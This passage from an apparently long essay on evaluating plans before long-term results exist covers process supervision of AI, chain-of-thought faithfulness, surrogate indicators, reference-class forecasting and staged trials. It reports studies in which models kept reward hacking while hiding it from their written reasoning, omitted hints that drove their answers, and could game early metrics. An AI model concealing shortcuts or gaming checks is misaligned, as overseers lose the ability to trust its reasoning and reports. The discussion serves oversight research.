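One remedy is to keep updating the judge. Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, and periodically retrained the model on the new labels. Tests with smaller models suggested that selecting examples this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful. But when they repeatedly retrained the small model used to select examples, the process became unstable for reasons they could not identify.

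Developers may also fail to notice that a measure has stopped working. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a review of 1,547 papers on AI agents that carry out long tasks, found that when final results are uninformative, researchers add feedback on individual steps in both training and testing. If the training and test feedback are based on the same idea of progress, an agent that exploits a flaw in that idea will also do well on the test.

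### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Google ran into a version of this problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, similar to the cheating in the MONA experiments, also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

During this small run, which was not part of any released model, language about hacking in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

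Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, there were 1,260 at the end. Silent shortcuts, which the model did not mention, would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. Those it did mention would have fallen only from 888 to about 801, so the 61% drop in hacking language would greatly overstate the decline in open cheating.

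In a comparable run, after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, the amount of hacking language stayed about the same, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change. These are only two small runs, but their results are consistent with earlier work by Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, who found that a model under strong pressure not to write about cheating learned to keep cheating without writing about it. Google treats the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

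That is a serious warning for process-based supervision, but the run differs from what Ought proposed. The model was penalized for revealing a fault, while shortcuts could apparently still earn it a high score. This teaches a model to keep taking shortcuts but stop explaining them. If the reward depended only on reviewers' judgment of each step, as in MONA, a shortcut that improved the outcome later would earn nothing extra, though the model would still have an incentive to impress reviewers.

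### Does the written reasoning show what drives the answer?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what leads the model to its answer. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that written reasoning might not be faithful, because most of a model's reasoning happens inside the network and not in the text.

Faithfulness is different from soundness. Suppose Ben recommends cutting salt because his brother sells salt substitutes, and then writes an excellent memo about the evidence. The memo is unfaithful because it leaves out his real reason, but a minister who can check all of it can still rely on it. If she can't check all of it, she has to trust that Ben looked for evidence against his plan and reported what he found, and his motive gives her a reason to doubt that.

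Researchers test for faithfulness by adding something to a question that should not affect the answer, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the model's explanation includes the reason for the change. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, including when it was wrong, and their explanations left out the pattern.

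Models that reason at length before answering are better at disclosing what influenced their answers, but they don't do so reliably. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In a second experiment, models learned to exploit shortcuts in artificial training tasks. In most of them, the models took the shortcut almost every time but mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

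At the start of Google's run, by contrast, the model mentioned nearly 89% of its shortcuts. These figures suggest that faithfulness varies across models and situations. In Google's case, it changed a great deal within one training run. The figures do not show that newer models are more honest, because the models, tasks and ways of counting all differed.

Writing out its reasoning can still help a model, however. Fan and colleagues also trained a version of their judge to mark the steps without first writing out its thoughts. Its step marking improved by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 for the version that wrote them out. When a problem is too hard to solve without working through it in writing, the text has to contain some of the reasoning, so a reviewer can learn more from it.

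How much a reviewer can learn also depends on how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model. The test did not exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew this at the time. A reviewer who finds no sign of a problem in such a model's reasoning has less reason to be reassured, although the ability does not show that the model is hiding anything.

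## How can a standard for good reasoning be tested before the final results arrive?

If a model's written reasoning can leave out what drives its plan, reviewers need evidence that the reasoning they approve leads to good results. For a ten-year programme, they need that evidence years before the results exist.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, worked out when a professional's judgment deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein admired fire commanders who found a good plan without comparing options. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions:

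- The environment has stable regularities, so that some clues reliably go with what happens next.
- The judge has had enough practice to learn these clues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders get plenty of feedback but don't meet the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. A person's confidence in a judgment is a poor substitute for either condition. It often depends on how consistent the evidence is, so several weak reports that repeat each other can make people very sure.

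Someone who reviews ten-year health programmes works in an environment with some regularities, at least in how drugs affect blood pressure. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in a "zero-validity" environment, where nothing useful predicts the outcome. That seems too strong, since Tetlock's nuclear specialists beat the base rate 25 years ahead. The second condition, adequate feedback, is the bigger problem. A reviewer may see two or three final results in a career, and Kahneman and Klein describe feedback on long-term judgments as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

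An AI reviewer could read every old programme in the archive in a day, which makes up for its lack of professional experience. But it can't learn from results that don't exist, and if it was trained on people's ratings, it learned what people like.

Feedback can also mislead when a prediction helps cause its own outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his hunches come true. A reviewer whose approval brings money can be misled in a similar way, because an approved programme may succeed thanks to the extra nurses it gets.

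### Fitting the standard to old cases

Researchers could give reviewers better feedback by identifying which features of the reasoning went with success in some old plans, then testing the resulting formula on the rest. Karvetski and colleagues did this with forecasters' rationales, and their formula also worked for new people and new questions.

A formula may do better than an expert here, because it applies weak clues the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formulas beat human judges in 63, did about as well in 65 and did worse in 8. But a formula needs many similar cases, a reliable measure of success and conditions that don't change much.

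Developers now train AI forecasters on resolved questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a model that reasons about each event four times and gives a probability each time. Once the event resolves, each attempt's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and training favours attempts that beat the average of the four. If the event happens and the probabilities were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the rewards are −0.51, −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11, so training makes reasoning like the last two more likely.

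*Do Your Own Research* (2026) also let the model search for its own evidence while training on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Its calibration (how well its probabilities match how often things happen) improved by 30–40%, and it made 2.25 searches per attempt instead of 3.8. On 265 questions, the trained model scored 0.254, nearly the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 (lower is better), and cost about a twentieth as much to run.

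Rewarding accurate forecasts doesn't guarantee reasoning that anyone can review. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone led to consistent reward hacking and incomplete reasoning. The researchers therefore first taught the model a style of scientific argument by having it imitate a small set of written arguments. This makes the reasoning easier to follow, but a scientific style can also make weak reasoning look sound.

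### From short horizons to long ones

The cases that have been resolved at any given time are mostly those that resolve quickly. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that collects questions at eight in the evening, looks up the answers at half past eight the next day, and discards any question it can't yet resolve. This is practical for daily training, but a ministry that did the same with health programmes would get a distorted record. Suppose 60 of 100 programmes finish on time and 80% of those succeed, while only 25% of the 40 late ones eventually do. The true success rate is 58%, but a study of only the programmes that finished on time would put it at 80%.

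A habit that works over short periods can also fail over long ones. If a government has a 5% chance of falling each year, a forecaster who always says it will survive is right 99% of the time over three months but only 60% of the time over ten years. A standard fitted to three-month questions would give high scores to explanations like "little time remains", which are useless in a ten-year plan.

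Professionals are often skilled at one part of their job and not at another that looks similar, a problem Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors who are good with hard figures, such as unpaid invoices, may be much worse at spotting fraud. Likewise, an adviser who is excellent at predicting next month's clinic openings may know little about deaths in year ten.

The direct test is to fit the standard to short-term results and see whether it predicts long-term ones. The ministry could do this with memos from the early 2010s, whose ten-year results are now known. It would need about 200 memos to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. If an AI scores the memos, its training data might already include the programmes' outcomes. Developers can start smaller, by training on questions that resolve within a month and testing on ones that take a year. If the standard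 can't predict results after a year, there is little reason to trust its predictions for ten years.

Fitting a standard to results also brings back some of the gaming that process-based supervision was meant to avoid. Suppose some regions in the archive under-reported deaths because local managers filled in the register themselves. Those regions' programmes would look successful, so a standard fitted to their results would give higher scores to plans that leave reporting to local managers. An AI system trained to meet this standard would propose such plans even though it was never rewarded for a falsified register. The MONA loan task had the same weakness when approval came from a copy of the model that was good at predicting the measured result.

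A simpler way for forecasting systems to get around a test is to find the answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that online searches can reveal outcomes when systems are tested on past events. *Do Your Own Research* used several layers of filters to exclude anything published after each question's cutoff date.

### Early indicators

The minister can't count lives saved after one year, but she can measure blood pressure. Medical researchers call a stand-in like this a surrogate. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for one in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once you know how the surrogate has developed, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell you nothing more about the final outcome:

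chance of death given surrogate and treatment = chance of death given surrogate

Extra heartbeats failed as a surrogate in the CAST heart-drug trial, because the drugs suppressed them and still killed people.

A single measurement rarely captures everything a programme does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into a prediction of the final result. Suppose older health records show that each point of lower blood pressure after one year goes with 0.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 people over ten years. Each extra percentage point of people who take their pills regularly goes with another 0.1 fewer. Anna then runs a one-year trial in randomly chosen towns. Compared with the other towns, blood pressure is 5 points lower and 20 percentage points more people take their pills. The predicted effect is:

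(5 × 0.6) + (20 × 0.1) = 5 fewer deaths per 1,000

This is right on average under three assumptions. The trial must compare groups that don't differ systematically, which random choice ensures. The two indicators together must meet Prentice's criterion. And early results must predict deaths in the trial towns just as they did in the older records.

Suppose the pills also make some patients dizzy, and the resulting falls kill 2 people per 1,000 over the ten years. Nobody measured dizziness, so the index still predicts 5 fewer deaths per 1,000 when the true reduction is 3. If falls kill 6 per 1,000, the programme causes a net increase of 1 death per 1,000, but the index still predicts 5 fewer. Measuring falls would correct this error, but someone would have to think of measuring them.

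The weights can be wrong too. People who take their pills regularly may also exercise more, in which case part of the 0.1 comes from exercise, and handing out pills won't produce that part. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how such hidden influences lead to overestimates and can even make a harmful change look good. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version meant to handle them.

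### How well early indicators have worked

Athey and colleagues tried their method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, that had assigned welfare recipients at random in the late 1980s. Over nine years, it raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. They hid the later results and predicted this figure from early employment, earnings and welfare payments, with weights estimated in three other places:

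| Early data used | Early effect on employment | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Anyone who assumed the effect at 18 months would last would have overestimated the later effect by nearly double. The index was almost exactly right at 18 months. At three months it was badly wrong but looked very precise, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 1.7 points. That range allows for chance but not for missing indicators.

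Athey and colleagues could tell that 18 months was enough because they had the nine-year results, without which the assumptions can't be tested. Even at 18 months, one assumption failed a test, because early results predicted later ones somewhat differently in Riverside than elsewhere. Dropping Prentice's criterion would leave a range from 18.6 points worse to 12.4 points better, which is too wide to be useful. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in earlier trials.

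Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran the same kind of check on nine long trials in poorer countries. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the trials had not measured some of the ways the programmes worked. The researchers could not tell whether the error grows as the wait gets longer, which is what the minister most needs to know.

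Technology companies have far more experience with this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months. That comparison covers only two months rather than ten years, though, and the participants agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce.

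Early indicators sometimes fail to predict long-term results. Facebook removed some quality rules, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. People click on low-quality posts at first and then gradually lose interest. An early indicator is most misleading when a change makes the product worse in a way that takes users time to notice.

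Choosing an early indicator also gives people something new to game. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, a company finds that users' activity on day 7 predicts their activity on day 60. If it then starts notifying users every seven days, day-7 activity will rise but no longer predict day-60 activity. A clinic could likewise phone its patients the week before the one-year check. Athey and colleagues expect several indicators to be harder to game than one, since a clickbait advert gets clicks but doesn't keep people on the website for long. Using several indicators helps against crude tricks, but an AI system trained on the index would still be rewarded for finding whatever they miss.

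### Starting from how similar plans turned out

Reference-class forecasting corrects a plan's estimate using the record of similar plans, without judging the plan's reasoning. It is meant as a remedy for the planning fallacy. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects, lists how far each one missed its estimate, and places the new project in that distribution. If half of earlier railways went at least 40% over budget, a new railway estimated at €1 billion needs a budget of €1.4 billion for an even chance of staying within it.

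Britain made the method compulsory for large transport projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that 39 projects approved after that went over budget by an average of 5%, compared with 38% in an earlier review of 50 large public projects. About 62% of the 39 projects stayed within budget, against a target of 50%. In the United States, which used other methods, 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget, against a target of 70%.

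Much of the British improvement comes from setting higher budgets. Raising a road's budget from £100 million to £138 million eliminates a 38% overrun, but the road still costs £138 million. An honest budget is still useful because the government may decide not to build. The comparison has other weaknesses, since the earlier review was not limited to transport, and Park's data leave out cancelled projects and any rise in costs before the design was complete.

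The correction also doesn't help much in judging any one project. Park's British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. Adding the same percentage to every plan in a class also doesn't change which one looks cheapest. The minister can therefore use the method to learn that screening programmes in general disappoint, but not whether Anna's is better than another screening plan.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles, and most of the comparisons it describes favoured the method. A study of Turkish buildings found it the most accurate early on, but other statistical methods did better once the design was finished. Another study found no clear reason to adopt it for transport in Iceland, where the estimates were already fairly accurate. Some critics argue that overruns come more from complexity and honest error than from bias.

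The choice of reference class can greatly change a corrected estimate. Cantarelli and colleagues cite average overruns of 40% for rail and 73% for information technology. A computerised signalling system estimated at €1 billion could reasonably belong to either class, so the corrected estimate could be €1.4 billion or €1.73 billion.

For plans written by an AI system, the obvious reference class is the system's own earlier plans. In the study of 43 research ideas, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by about two points out of ten once researchers had carried them out. A reviewer could subtract that much from the next such proposal's score, but the reference class goes out of date with every new model.

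Planners who know about the correction can cancel it out by lowering their estimates. If the standard uplift is 38% and an honest estimate is £100 million, a planner who writes £80 million gets a budget of about £110 million, and the project will again go 25% over. An AI system that chooses its own reference class could do the same by picking a favourable one. Flyvbjerg, who brought the method into planning, therefore expected little from it where planners mislead on purpose. Kahneman was more hopeful, provided that an independent agency does the checking, and Park thinks the British results support him. The correction can also make budgets too generous. If success means staying within budget, a generous budget makes it easy to achieve, and managers tend to spend whatever contingency they have.

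### Committing in stages

The minister can pay for a first stage instead of approving or rejecting the whole programme. She can have Anna write down beforehand what should happen in that stage, and continue only if it does. Anna might predict that 70% of patients will still be taking their pills after a year, and agree that the ministry should stop if fewer than 55% are.

Suppose the full programme costs €1 billion and brings benefits worth €2 billion if it works in ordinary towns, which has a 40% chance, and nothing otherwise. Approving it outright loses €200 million on average. Now add a €50 million trial that gives the right answer 90% of the time:

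| What happens | Chance | Gain or loss before the cost of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Works, and passes the trial | 36% | +€1 billion |
| Doesn't work, but passes | 6% | −€1 billion |
| Fails the trial | 58% | 0 |

The average is now a gain of €250 million (0.36 − 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.25 billion). The trial turns a bad bet into a good one even though nobody reasons better about the original evidence.

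All of this depends on the 90%. If patients take their pills in the first year and the harm from falls appears only in year six, nearly every bad programme will pass. The minister has then paid for the trial and lost a year in which a good programme would have been saving lives. Stages work best when the assumption most likely to be wrong can be checked early. Kahneman and Klein recommend finding that assumption with a premortem, in which team members imagine that their plan has been a disaster and take two minutes to write down why.

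Recorded predictions also provide some of the feedback that reviewers of slow plans lack. Anna's memo could include twenty first-year predictions about how many nurses will be hired, clinics opened and patients return. The ministry would then have twenty scores for her by next spring, instead of waiting decades for twenty programmes to finish. Nobody can reinterpret these predictions afterwards, which limits outcome bias. *FutureWorld* likewise stores each AI forecast a day before looking up the answer. Judging advisers on both these scores and their reasoning would resemble the hybrid accountability that worked fairly well for forecasters.

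These scores measure short-term skill, so they have the same problem with long horizons as scores on any other resolved questions. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating an early indicator requires at least some long-run experiments, and that even a few are very valuable. The ministry should therefore follow the first trial towns, and the towns it compared them with, for the full ten years, whatever it decides after the first year. The results will come too late for Anna's programme, but they will help the next minister.

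The case for stages is mostly arithmetic, but organisations can easily lose the benefit by relaxing their targets. After a disappointing year, a minister who has announced the programme on television may decide that 52% is close enough to the 55% target.

Testing a plan in stages also gives planners a reason to make the first stage look good. Anna could pick the ten towns with the best clinics, or predict things that are almost certain, such as that at least one clinic will open. To guard against this, the ministry can choose the towns at random and have somebody else write the questions. If the planner is an AI system and the stage results are used to train it, the system gains from anything in its plan that raises the first-year figures, including tricks that reviewers miss. That incentive is weaker if the ministry uses the results only to decide on funding. But a ministry that tries one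 AI system after another until one does well in the first year is also selecting for good first-year figures, and may end up with a system that is good at producing them and little else.
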